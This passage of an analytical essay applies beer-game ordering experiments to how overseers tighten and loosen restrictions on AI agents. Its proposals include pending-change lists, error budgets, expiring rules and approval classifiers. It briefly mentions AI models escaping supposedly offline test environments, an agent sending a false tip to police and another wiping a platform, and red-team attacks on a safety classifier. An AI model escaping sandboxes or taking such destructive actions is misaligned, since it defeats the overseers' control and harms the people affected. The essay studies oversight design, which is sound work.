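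Amodei proposed that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a wait of that length might have been enough to catch it. But the January break-in went unnoticed for far longer, and a laboratory that missed a similar incident for as long would have finished the wait believing that nothing had happened.

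## Which decision aids reduced swings in experiments

A decision aid can reduce swings by getting people to count what they have already ordered, which would raise the supply-line weight β. It can also reduce swings while β stays low, for example by shortening the delay or making people respond less strongly to a shortage, but an aid that leaves β low may stop working if the delay grows. Most aids tested on people in the beer game reduced swings without clearly raising β.

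### Showing players each other's stock

Croson and Donohue repeated their experiment with random but known demand, using another 44 students. The game and the customers' purchases were the same, but every screen now showed a bar chart of the current stock or shortage at all four stages. They hoped that players who could see a supplier running out would understand why deliveries were late and keep better track of their own orders.

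With the chart, the variance of orders fell by 51.5 per cent for distributors and 37.2 per cent for factories, but only 8.5 per cent for wholesalers and 5.6 per cent for retailers. An extra case on order still reduced a player's next order by only 0.03 of a case, the same as without the chart, and 42 of the 44 students gave it less weight than a case in stock. The chart probably helped players at the top of the chain foresee what those below them would order, but it did not help them remember their own orders. Croson and Donohue suspect that most of the benefit comes from sending the retailer's stock figures to the factory and little from sending the factory's to the retailer, but they did not test the two separately.

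The reported p-value for the overall fall in variance is 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a fall this large about three times in 100. But the test statistic gives that figure only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the chart could make swings worse. A two-sided test gives about 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The journal *Management Science* later organised repeats of ten well-known experiments, including this one, at several universities. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharing stock figures lowered the median variance from 30.9 to 19.8 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (p = 0.048), but only from 20.5 to 17.6 at the University of Texas at Dallas (p = 0.221). *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes the results as consistent across sites and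 in line with the originals, which is too generous for this experiment. At Wisconsin, however, the average variance rose because a few players ordered wildly. Sharing stock figures therefore seems to help the typical player somewhat, but it does not prevent the worst cases.

### Shorter delays, sales figures and displays

In *Supply Chain Decision Making* (2004), Joel Steckel, Sunil Gupta and Anirvan Banerji tested two changes that companies often make together, shortening the delays in ordering and shipping and showing every player what customers were buying. Shorter delays improved performance, as one would expect, since players then have less stock on order to lose track of. Sales figures helped when customer demand jumped once and then stayed constant, but not reliably when demand kept changing along an S-shaped curve. The researchers suggest that constantly changing sales figures can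 distract players from the orders and stock they have to manage.

A simpler aid is to show people the number they forget. Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, displayed each player's total outstanding orders on the screen, so nobody had to work out the total from past orders and deliveries. Among teams with no other help, orders still varied more at one stage than at the stage below it in 17 of 24 comparisons. Every group had the display, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Orders varied somewhat less than in Croson and Donohue's experiment, but that experiment used different students and a different sequence of customer purchases.

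Many players told Wu and Katok afterwards that they had trouble understanding what outstanding orders were. Participants in Sterman's capital investment experiment could also see their outstanding orders throughout and mostly ignored them. People apparently need to know how to use the figure as well as see it. One untested remedy is to show players a single total of stock plus outstanding orders, so that they can't leave out the orders when they check their position.

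Haines and Hodges (2024) studied presentation more directly in *Decisional Guidance to Promote Motivation in Supply Chain Decision Making*, using a version of the beer game. Displaying information about stock and incoming orders had a significant effect on performance, but they concluded that distributing information among all the participants probably overloads them and makes them less motivated to improve. This fits the mixed results with sales figures. More information is useful only if it bears on the next decision, and a screen that shows everything may make it harder to notice the one number people neglect.

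### A reserve of stock

Croson and colleagues got the largest improvement from a simple change by giving every player 12 cases at the start. In their baseline experiment, where demand was constant and announced, players had started with none. In theory players didn't need the reserve, but it lowered the median standard deviation of orders, a measure of how much they vary, from 15.7 cases to 3.8, and the median team's cost from $9,151 to $1,890.

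A team that left the reserve untouched and ordered four cases every week would have paid $1,152 to store it. The typical team therefore wasted more than $700, but far less than the teams without a reserve lost. Croson and colleagues excluded five teams for extreme ordering, three of the ten with a reserve and two of the ten without. Including them does not change the result.

Players with a reserve had a median β of 0.24, against 0.08 for those without, but this difference could be due to chance. Their response strength α was lower, at 0.26 against 0.47. Croson and colleagues compare the players with drivers. A driver who follows the car in front too closely has to brake hard whenever it slows, while one who has left more room can ease off the accelerator. Similarly, a player with 12 cases in stock can let a small surprise pass, but a player with none falls behind on deliveries at once and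 may order in a panic.

The reserve saved more than it cost, partly because a missing case cost twice as much per week as a case in stock. Croson and colleagues warn that a reserve could be too expensive for perishable or custom-made goods. It also protects people only from errors smaller than the reserve, and a player who still forgets the orders she has placed may eventually make a larger one.

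### Telling people the rule

Croson and colleagues also ran a version in which all 40 players read and heard the best rule before the game. The rule was to order just enough cases to bring the total in stock and on order to 16, or 12 for the factory. Everyone knew that everyone else had heard it.

The median standard deviation of orders fell by about two thirds, to 5.4 cases. But the median β was 0.10, almost the same as without the instruction, even though players had been told to count what was on order. Three quarters of the players ordered something other than four cases before anything around them had changed, about as many as in the baseline. On average, these players ordered 6.3 cases too many, compared with 2.6 in the baseline.

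Players with computer partners also heard the rule. They are best compared with human retailers in the other versions, who received steady orders too. The standard deviation was 1.7 cases for players with computer partners, 3.9 for retailers in the baseline and 2.5 for retailers who had only heard the rule. The difference between 1.7 and 2.5 could easily be due to chance, so the rule itself may have produced most of the benefit.

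The low median β in this version, 0.14, leaves out the players who did best. Nine of the 40 players ordered four cases every week, as they should have. Nobody can estimate how much weight they gave to outstanding orders, because neither their orders nor their stock ever changed. Instruction and reliable partners may have worked completely for about a quarter of the players and left most of the others as likely to forget outstanding orders as before.

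The median α was between 0.24 and 0.28 in all three versions with an aid, compared with 0.47 in the baseline. None of these results is conclusive alone, but the median fell by a similar amount in all three. The most likely explanation is that a reserve, a shared rule or a reliable partner makes people calmer about shortages.

### Practice and discussion

Wu and Katok divided 192 participants among six versions of the game to see whether training works better when people can talk about it. Some teams had no practice. In others, each player first practised one position for 20 weeks, and in the rest, each player practised by running all four positions alone, walking between four computers. Everyone then had ten minutes to study the game, alone or in discussion with their team, before playing for 48 weeks without talking. The table gives the median standard deviation of orders in each version.

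| Practice | Study alone | Team discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 20 weeks in one position | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| 20 weeks running all four positions | 2.77 | 1.75 |

Neither practice nor discussion alone made a difference that Wu and Katok could distinguish from chance. The clearest improvement came from running the whole supply chain and then discussing it, but the p-value for adding discussion was 0.047 in a one-sided test, one of 15 such comparisons. However, this version had the lowest variability of the six tested, which makes a chance result less likely.

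People who practised running the whole chain often learned the right idea but could not put it into practice. Ten of the 32 players who practised this way but could not talk to each other said afterwards that they had planned to keep their orders steady. One wholesaler wanted to "iron out the problem slowly" so that the supplier could predict the orders. These plans failed when a teammate who had drawn a different lesson placed a huge order. People who could talk but had not practised had little to tell each other. They rated the usefulness of discussion at 4.85 out of 7, compared with 6.57 among those who had practised in one position and 5.88 among those who had practised running the whole chain.

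The figure of 1.75 is lower than the standard deviation of customers' own purchases, 2.74. Three of the seven teams in that version came close to a plan in which the retailer kept a reserve and absorbed the variation in customers' purchases, while everyone else ordered four cases every week. A wholesaler who has agreed to order four cases each week doesn't need to remember what is on order. Wu and Katok judged the aids by the variability of orders, so their result does not show that anyone's β rose. Agreement on such a plan could explain much of the improvement without any rise in β.

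Practice helped Fu and Gonzalez's players more than Wu and Katok's, but the first group had 20 full rounds, while the second had one practice game of less than half the normal length. A one-day exercise is therefore unlikely to stop people from forgetting, though it may give a team enough shared experience to agree on a plan.

### Letting a rule decide

If people hear a good rule and don't follow it, the rule can place the orders instead. Psychologists have found that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements can outperform the expert, because it applies the same weights to the same facts every time. In the beer game, Sterman replaced the players with ordering rules fitted to their decisions. This cut costs by only about 5 per cent, whereas his benchmark, the same rule with the best settings, cut them by about 90 per cent.

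Consistency alone would have saved the average team about $100, while the best settings would have saved more than $1,800. Random slips and changes of mind caused only about a twentieth of the avoidable cost. Almost all the rest came from players' targets and the weights they gave to shortages and outstanding orders. An organisation that automates its staff's usual way of deciding will consistently repeat most of their mistakes.

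The saving of nine tenths is probably too optimistic for a rule chosen in advance, because Sterman selected the settings that suited his game's single jump in demand. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) made a tougher comparison in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They simulated a similar chain with random demand, set the rule's targets using 400 demand sequences, and tested it on 1,000 others. The rule, which counts everything on order, cost an average of 594 per game, 56 per cent less than the 1,336 for a rule with the average weights of Sterman's players.

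That comparison is also imperfect, because Sterman estimated the human weights in a game with a different pattern of demand. In both cases, the designers knew the costs of a shortage and a surplus, so they could calculate a good target. A rule that counts everything on order will steer smoothly towards its target even if the target is bad.

### Language models as players

A language model can also make the decisions, and it can use warnings and reports that a formula can't. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had models play all four positions of the beer game for 25 weeks and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions at Georgia Tech. Older models ran up about twice the students' costs. Newer models that reason before answering did better, with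 costs 33 per cent lower for GPT-5 mini and 77 per cent lower for Qwen-3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights.

Costs varied widely between identical games. Over 30 games with the same customers and instructions, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. The standard deviation of costs was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. Qwen-3 4B's orders varied more between games at the factory than at the shop, and the variation grew as the weeks passed. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week, so the models were creating the swings themselves.

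Long and colleagues tried to remove this randomness by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers before each order and using the most common one, but the games varied as much as before. Averaging out the accidental part of decisions also did little in Sterman's work, where it saved 5 per cent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable way of managing stock and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to shortages and neglecting what was on order.

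Jiang and colleagues measured that neglect in models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, using Croson and Donohue's version of the game. They ran each arrangement of models 32 times, and in every arrangement the models gave less weight to cases on order than to cases in stock. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model avoided the usual human errors when ordering for a single sales period, but were disappointing at preventing swings in the beer game. This suggests that a model can make good one-off decisions and still have poor control when the effects of its decisions are delayed.

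Newer models take more of the supply line into account. In November 2026, Joo and colleagues tested four current models in a supply chain whose goods came through a port. The table shows how much weight each model put on the supply line relative to stock, and how its costs in normal weather compared with those of the simple rule.

| Player | Share of supply line counted | Extra cost over the simple rule |
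|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69 to 90 per cent | 4 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47 to 80 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 to 84 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 27 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Rule with the average weights of Sterman's players | 34 per cent | 116 per cent |

The ranges cover the four positions in the chain. Sonnet tended to order slightly more at two of them when more was already on the way, as some of Croson and Donohue's students had. All four models had lower costs than the rule with human weights, but none did as well as a simple spreadsheet formula. Joo and colleagues ran the models with little reasoning effort, one set of instructions and ten demand sequences, so the ranking could change with other settings.

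### How the models reacted to a warning

That experiment mainly tested what happens when a warning may be false. On day 11 the models learned that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30, and a day later they learned whether the port would close. The importer would lose about 12 units of supply if it did, so the expected loss was at first six units. In simulations, the best response was for the importer alone to add about half the expected loss to its target stock, which saved about 1 per cent of the chain's costs.

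Terra's chain ordered about as much extra as a chain whose importer added the full expected loss. Sol's chain ordered nearly twice that extra amount, Sonnet's more than twice and Opus's more than three times. In those three chains, even the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up noticeably, although neither received goods directly through the port. The warning raised average costs in all four chains. Costs rose with every demand sequence for Opus and Sonnet, but the increases for Terra and Sol could be chance. Even when the port closed, no model gained from the warning on average.

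Opus counted most of its supply line and still reacted most strongly to the warning, so remembering what is on order doesn't protect a decision-maker from giving a warning too much weight in the first place. Sonnet counted the least and lost the most, which suggests that forgetting orders increases the losses from overreaction, though four models are too few to establish this.

### Limits and further training for the models

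Long and colleagues reduced the worst errors by limiting each agent's spending over the game to a budget based on twice the total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, the limit lowered the average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of the worst game by 45 per cent, and it cut the variation between games from 26 to 12 per cent of the average. In another comparison in the same paper, the average cost for this model fell by only 3 per cent, so the benefit seems to depend on the set-up. Savings for three other models ranged from 25 to 41 per cent.

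A spending limit works like a cap on α. It stops a panicking agent from placing an enormous order, but the agent may still forget what it has already ordered. Choosing the limit also requires some idea of what customers will buy, because a limit that is too tight would prevent the agent from responding to a real surge, and one that is too loose would never take effect.

Training the model on the game worked better. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. One shared model learned from the experience of all four positions. On the standard beer game, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst game fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Each model had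 learned to lower only its own position's costs, as people do when their company judges them only on their own department's results.

Studies differ on whether models benefit from seeing each other's stock. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing this information lowered the median variance of orders by 10 to 41 per cent, depending on the model. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock and pipeline figures helped little and often made swings worse, whereas sharing the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 7 to 38 per cent. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of volatility helped an older model, but more advanced models did better with the current figure alone. The two studies used different models and instructions, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

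### Whether an AI adviser would share the bias

An AI adviser could remove part of the human bias, but only with the right model, and it might introduce a new error. Terra would probably account for orders already placed better than most of Sterman's players did, but Sonnet might be no better than those players. A buyer can't tell the two models apart by their general ability or by how sensible their explanations are. Joo and colleagues suggest checking whether a model orders less when more is already on the way, and testing it on false alarms as well as real ones.

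Better advice for one participant could harm the group. When Jiang and colleagues put a stronger model in charge of the wholesaler, distributor or factory and left weaker ones elsewhere, that position's costs fell but the whole chain's rose. The problem disappeared when the models could see each other's stock. The researchers scored each agent on its own costs, so the increase may have had more to do with incentives than with intelligence, though real organisations often have similar incentives.

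In all these experiments the models placed the orders themselves, so the results don't show what a person would do with a model's advice. Croson and colleagues' players heard perfect advice and largely failed to apply it. A person might likewise accept an adviser's recommendation in quiet weeks and overrule it in a shortage, when she needs it most. She might also rely on the adviser so heavily that she stops noticing its mistakes.

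Researchers could also study such questions more cheaply by having language models play the people. Zhang and colleagues tried this with nine of the experiments repeated in *Management Science*. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect, but their answers were not spread out the way people's were. They are therefore useful for a first trial of an aid but unreliable for judging its safety, because a few extreme players cause much of the damage in the beer game.

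The table ranks the aids by the strength of the evidence, so an aid with a larger effect may rank lower. The rule comes first because its advantage follows from arithmetic and has appeared in two separate simulations, but it would work only if people didn't override it.

| Aid | Evidence | Effect on swings or costs | Effect on the supply-line weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that places the orders | Simulations by Sterman and by Joo and colleagues | Costs about 90 and 56 per cent lower than with human weights | The rule counts everything |
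| Seeing each other's stock | Croson and Donohue, with two repeats, one inconclusive | Variance down by half for distributors and over a third for factories, little change below them | None |
| A reserve of stock | One experiment by Croson and colleagues | Standard deviation of orders down 76 per cent | No clear change |
| Hearing the best rule | One experiment by Croson and colleagues | Standard deviation of orders down 66 per cent | No clear change |
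| Shorter delays | One experiment by Steckel, Gupta and Banerji, supported by theory | Better performance | Helps even if it stays low |
| Practice in running the whole chain, then discussion | One experiment by Wu and Katok | Standard deviation of orders down 42 per cent | Unknown |
| Language models in place of people | Long and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Joo and colleagues | Newer models 33 to 77 per cent cheaper than students, with large variation between games | From none to 90 per cent, depending on the model |
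| Seeing customer sales | One experiment by Steckel, Gupta and Banerji | Helps with some patterns of demand and not others | Unknown |
| Clearer displays | Haines and Hodges; Wu and Katok had no comparison group | Some effect on performance | Unknown |

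## How the aids could be applied to AI restrictions

The most reliable aid in the beer game was a formula that placed the orders. An AI overseer can't copy it, because the formula needs a target and nobody knows how much restriction is right. But she can still count the corrections whose effects haven't shown yet, a part of the formula that most players left out. No known study has tried the procedures below on people who set AI permissions. The reasons to expect them to help come from the ordering experiments, the earlier numerical illustration, and years of use of similar procedures in software, law and banking.

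### A list of pending changes

An overseer could keep a written list of the restrictions she has added or lifted whose effects she cannot yet see. Each entry would give the date the change took effect, the date by which its effect should show, the evidence to look for, and how much of the problem she expects it to solve. Suppose she hears of incidents two months late, and on 3 March she starts requiring approval for every deletion on a live system. That entry should stay on the list until at least 3 May. A report that reaches her on 12 April concerns an incident from February, before the new rule, so it is not evidence that the rule has failed.

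Showing overseers the list of pending changes is probably not enough, because most players still didn't account properly for their outstanding orders when they could see them or had been told the best rule. Players in the baseline experiment by Croson and colleagues also misjudged how much should be on order. For most positions, stock and outstanding orders should have totaled 16 cases, but the median player aimed for 4.42. Overseers should therefore have to use the list when they make a decision. Before proposing a new restriction, the overseer would write down how much of the problem will remain if every pending change works as expected, and a colleague would reject any proposal without that figure.

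Sometimes an overseer should add a second restriction before she knows whether the first is enough. Suppose the first has a 90 per cent chance of being enough, and she needs two months to find out. If it fails, she expects $1 million of damage in that time. A second restriction would cost $50,000 in lost work and prevent $100,000 of damage on average, so she should add it, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. She can then use the list to remember to remove it once she knows that the first one worked.

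### The illustration with each aid

The overseer in the earlier illustration had 30 approvals and needed 50. Each month she tried to close half the gap she saw, and each change took three months to show. The table shows the result if she does one thing differently.

| What the overseer does | Highest number of approvals | Stays within 2 of the target from |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores pending changes | 65 | Month 40 |
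| Counts 34 per cent of them, the average in Sterman's beer game | 57.6 | Month 13 |
| Counts all of them | Never above 50 | Month 6 |
| Counts all of them, but crosses each one off a month early | 55.6 | Month 10 |
| Counts all of them, but each change is half as strong again as she expects | 56.3 | Month 7 |
| Ignores them, but tries to close only 14 per cent of the gap | Never above 50 | Month 12 |
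| Ignores them, but sees each effect after two months | 55 | Month 7 |

A list with mistakes still works much better than no list, but the mistakes matter. For example, an overseer who has never measured how long she takes to notice an incident will misdate her entries.

The overseer who responds weakly doesn't need a list, but she leaves her agents under-restricted for longer. Summed monthly from month 0 to month 12, the missing approvals total 137 for her and 80 for the overseer who counts everything. That may be a reasonable trade-off where the worst outcome is an hour of rework, but it is a bad one where a single missing approval could let an agent do something irreversible.

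Learning of effects one month sooner lowers the peak by ten, which is more than counting a third of the pending changes lowers it. A laboratory could measure its detection speed by planting harmless fake incidents in its own records and timing how long its reviewers take to find them, much as Anthropic's research vendor planted dangerous-looking prompts to test users. The fakes should include kinds of misconduct that have not happened yet, since companies tend to speed up detection only for the kind of accident they had most recently.

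### Several overseers and one list

Two overseers who each remembered their own changes, but didn't know the other's, also pushed the number to 65. If they shared a list, each would order ten approvals in the first month, see that 20 were pending, and stop. The number would reach exactly 50 in month 3. Three overseers would still overshoot to 60, because each would order ten before reading what the others had ordered. To avoid this, they would have to take turns or agree on shares beforehand.

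Bank regulators already keep a public list of this sort. When lending is growing dangerously fast, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital (owners' money that absorbs losses). They can set this countercyclical buffer anywhere from zero to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, or higher if they choose. According to the Basel Committee's international guidance, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), authorities announce an increase up to 12 months before it applies, while a cut takes effect at once. They should review the evidence at least every quarter and treat the standard measure of excess lending as a starting point for judgement. When they release the buffer, they should say how long they expect the release to last. A dashboard on the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page shows each country's current rate and any change already announced.

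Regulators need to relax restrictions quickly in a banking crisis, because banks that are short of capital stop lending, whereas an AI overseer would need to impose restrictions quickly after an incident and could relax them later. The list and the stated duration would still be useful for AI. A laboratory, the companies that use its models and their regulator could each use the list to see what the others had started, although the laboratory might have to keep the details of some safeguards from attackers.

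The buffer seems to work as intended. *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024) examined 170 banks in 25 European Union countries between 2013 and 2020. When authorities released the buffer in the pandemic, lending growth at the banks with the least spare capital rose by up to 0.65 percentage points for about three quarters. This gain exceeded the loss of lending while the banks were building up the buffer. The Basel Committee (2022) was more cautious and found weaker evidence for releases of this buffer than for other temporary cuts in capital requirements, perhaps because authorities had rarely used the buffer. Both studies measured lending and did not test whether a published list keeps regulators from overcorrecting.

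Authorities have also learned that they can release a buffer only if they have already built one. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that more authorities now keep the buffer above zero even when risks look normal.

### Room for mistakes

In the beer game, players who started with a reserve of stock had much smaller swings and seemed calmer about shortages. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a way to undo their actions. A company can hold deleted files for a week before erasing them, keep backups that the agent can't reach, and have the agent work on a copy of the live system. Grigorev added similar protections after his agent wiped his platform.

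Such a reserve also reduces the need for approvals. In the earlier example, a $2 approval that prevented a $5,000 loss was worthwhile if more than 1 in 2,500 actions was harmful. If backups cut the loss to $100 of someone's time, that threshold rises to 1 in 50. The user then sees far fewer prompts and has less reason to stop reading them.

Restoring a backup can't undo a sent email, a leaked password or a false tip to the police. For actions like these, the reserve has to be a barrier, such as a test environment with no internet access. The barrier also needs testing, because the environments that Anthropic's models escaped from were supposed to be offline.

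### Narrowing access in steps

An overseer who can only switch an agent on or off must either do nothing or stop all its work. Sorting actions by the harm they can do would let her restrict only some of them. If each approval costs $2, a person should check an action that could lose $50 only if more than 1 in 25 goes wrong. Larger possible losses justify checks at lower error rates, so the same evidence about an agent's mistakes can justify requiring approval to delete a database but not to rename a file.

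Microsoft announced controls of this kind on 19 October 2026. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented them as a way to contain the risk from agents inside a company. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes how they are meant to work. An agent receives only the access its task requires, only for as long as the task lasts, and never more than the employee responsible for it has. Software keeps assessing the agent's risk during the task. If the risk rises, the agent may be able to read data but not change it, or may need a person's approval for a consequential action. At the highest risk level, the company can isolate or stop the agent. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported that access tightens as an agent's risk rises.

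Permissions that end with the task would address the allow-rules that Claude Code users write once and never revoke. Because the controls act during the task, they also leave little delay in which to overshoot. The delay would return if the risk score averaged an agent's conduct over several weeks, since the score would stay high after the agent had improved. There is little experience with these controls so far, as the task-based permissions were still in preview on 17 November, according to *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026). Microsoft (2026) announced a related feature that day, also in preview, which gives agents temporary administrative access.

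### Thresholds agreed before an incident

Software engineers at Google decide in advance how many failures they will accept. If a service should answer 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, the remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) gives the example of an online game that may fail 1,000 times if it receives a million requests in four weeks. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the figures, and the team reconsiders the policy after a year.

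While nobody was upset, the team chose both the response and the condition for ending it, which removes some of the pressure to do something dramatic after a bad day. Google's engineers also use milder steps first. Under a policy that Google Cloud describes, they start with an automatic alert and then ask the developers for help. They block releases only when the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause.

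*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) warns that a freeze on releases can cause the next round of failures. Developers keep writing changes during the freeze, and all of them reach users together when it ends, so Google expects an unusually bad week after a holiday freeze. An overseer who lifts a dozen AI restrictions on the same day takes a similar risk, and if something breaks, she won't know which removal caused it. Hilton and colleagues also prefer to measure the error budget over a rolling period instead of a calendar month. Under a calendar rule, overspending the budget on the first day stops releases for the whole month, while the same failure on day 28 may stop nothing.

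In a survey reported in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), 46 per cent of respondents used such targets. Of those, 90 per cent took some action after missing a target, but 54 per cent did not review their targets regularly. The survey didn't cover whether agreeing on a target beforehand had made the companies' responses steadier.

Error budgets suit services that fail hundreds of times a month. An agent that causes serious damage once a year is expected to cause 0.08 incidents in four weeks, so a budget for such incidents would almost always be untouched, and a single incident would overspend it. The overseer would have to count something more frequent, such as attempts that a monitor blocked. A laboratory could game this count by making its monitor less sensitive, since it would then record fewer attempts and appear safer. An outside evaluator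 who checks a random sample of the raw records would make this harder. The count may also poorly predict the rare disaster that the overseer cares about most.

With a single threshold, a restriction can keep switching on and off. In the earlier example, the overseer required approvals once her estimate passed 1.2 incidents per 1,000 agent-weeks, and could drop them after 167 quiet agent-weeks. She could instead agree beforehand to keep them until the estimate fell to 1.0, which would take 500 quiet agent-weeks, or about a year for ten agents. The approvals in the extra period would cost about $180 more in total than they saved, which may be less than the cost of changing everyone's working habits twice.

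### Restrictions that expire

A sunset clause gives a restriction an expiry date, so it can't outlast its purpose merely because everyone has forgotten it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that temporary laws grew from 3.49 per cent of legislation in Israel's first parliament to 15.41 per cent in its nineteenth, and that most of those he studied expired. He found less support for the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British body that works with parliaments abroad, judged that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency laws. Both findings can be true, because a parliament may let a minor tax rule lapse and still renew an emergency power every time.

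An expiry date can also create the swings it is meant to prevent. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government. It expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explains that Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again until 3 February, when the president signed a renewal to the end of September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

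The protection had lapsed and been restored twice in about four months, seemingly because of the budget calendar and not because anyone had learned something new about the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observed that companies could hardly tell whether to rely on it. Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has since approved another short extension, to 11 December 2026.

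An overseer of AI can avoid some of this by attaching a test to the date. For example, Anthropic's suspension of live internet access could end once a model had behaved well on simulated websites. If the model misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 runs on average, 3,000 runs without misconduct would happen by luck only about 5 per cent of the time. So 3,000 clean runs would be fair evidence of a lower rate, provided the runs were independent and the model treated simulated sites like real ones. The date should also allow for slow detection, because a laboratory that takes 72 days to find an incident learns almost nothing from a 30-day restriction.

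The overseer must also decide what happens if the date passes and nobody has run the test. A restriction that guards against a minor nuisance can lapse, but one that guards against harm that could be irreversible should stay in force until someone shows that it is safe to lift. This choice matters even more in legislation, because opponents of a law that lapses by default know when to lobby and need only prevent a vote.

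### Automated approval

These aids don't help a user who has stopped reading approval prompts. She has no pending changes to forget, and she would probably stop reading a list too. A classifier that reviews the actions addresses the problem more directly because it doesn't tire, and it blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples of misconduct. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed these attacks to be hard, so the 7 per cent doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary work. Anthropic set the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command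 herself. Companies can also add their own prohibitions.

Rules of this kind keep a few limits from wearing away while the rest become more convenient. They also move the problem from thousands of users, who loosened and tightened their own settings at different times, to one laboratory, which can change the classifier for nearly all of them at once. If the laboratory overcorrects, it affects everyone who depends on the classifier, so it needs the list of pending changes more than its users do.

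### Matching the aid to the cause

An overseer should choose an aid that fits the reason her restrictions are going wrong. The table splits the third original explanation in two because justified tightening and political tightening need different responses.

| Explanation | Aids that should help | Aids that would do little or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten pending changes | A list of pending changes, shared where several overseers act; faster detection; smaller corrections | Automated approval, which leaves the overseer's own decisions as they were |
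| Gradual loosening until an incident | Automated approval, permissions that end with the task, reversible actions, a few fixed prohibitions | A list of pending changes, since nothing is pending |
| Justified tightening | A review date, so that the restriction ends when the evidence changes | Anything that delays the first response |
| Political tightening | Thresholds and renewal tests agreed and published before an incident | A list of pending changes, since officials already know what is on it |

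Published thresholds make it easier to see when a politician has departed from them, though they won't stop a determined one. They can also give a cautious official some protection from blame. If an agent causes damage while the count is still within the agreed limit, she can point to a rule that others accepted beforehand.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the first of these explanations directly. Each participant would supervise a simulated agent for 48 rounds, each representing a month, and decide how many of 100 types of action need approval. A monthly report would show how far the participant's setting had been from the right number some months earlier. Participants would lose money for each approval requirement above or below the right number. That number would occasionally jump, as if a new model had replaced the old one, so that the gap would not depend only on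 the participant's decisions.

Half the participants would get reports with a short delay, and half with a much longer one. Within each half, some would also see a list of their pending changes and the date each should show its effect. The short delay must be at least two months. With a delay of one month, every change has shown its effect by the next decision, so nothing is pending and β has no meaning.

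The researchers could then estimate each person's response strength and supply-line weight from this equation:

change in approvals = α × (reported gap − β × pending changes)

Croson and colleagues checked the precision of their estimates with 500 simulated repeats for each player. The typical 95 per cent confidence interval for β, based on 48 weeks of orders, was 0.29 wide, so one person's estimate is rough. The estimates also varied greatly between people, with a standard deviation of 0.34 in the baseline.

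With the same spread and 40 people in each of its four groups, the new experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the list raised β by 0.15 on average. Testing whether the list helps more when the delay is long would take about four times as many people, or roughly 640. The researchers should also compare everyone's losses and overshoots, because β can't be estimated for someone who finds a good setting and leaves it alone.

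Two further versions would test the rival explanations. In the first, reports would arrive immediately, but serious damage would be rare and lost work would be visible every month. If participants still loosened the limits too far, forgotten changes could not be the reason. In the second, participants would see everything, but an audience would judge them only on whether an incident had just happened. Participants who took all their pending changes into account and still added too many restrictions would be responding to blame. Some participants should be people who set permissions for AI agents at work, since they may have learned habits that students lack.
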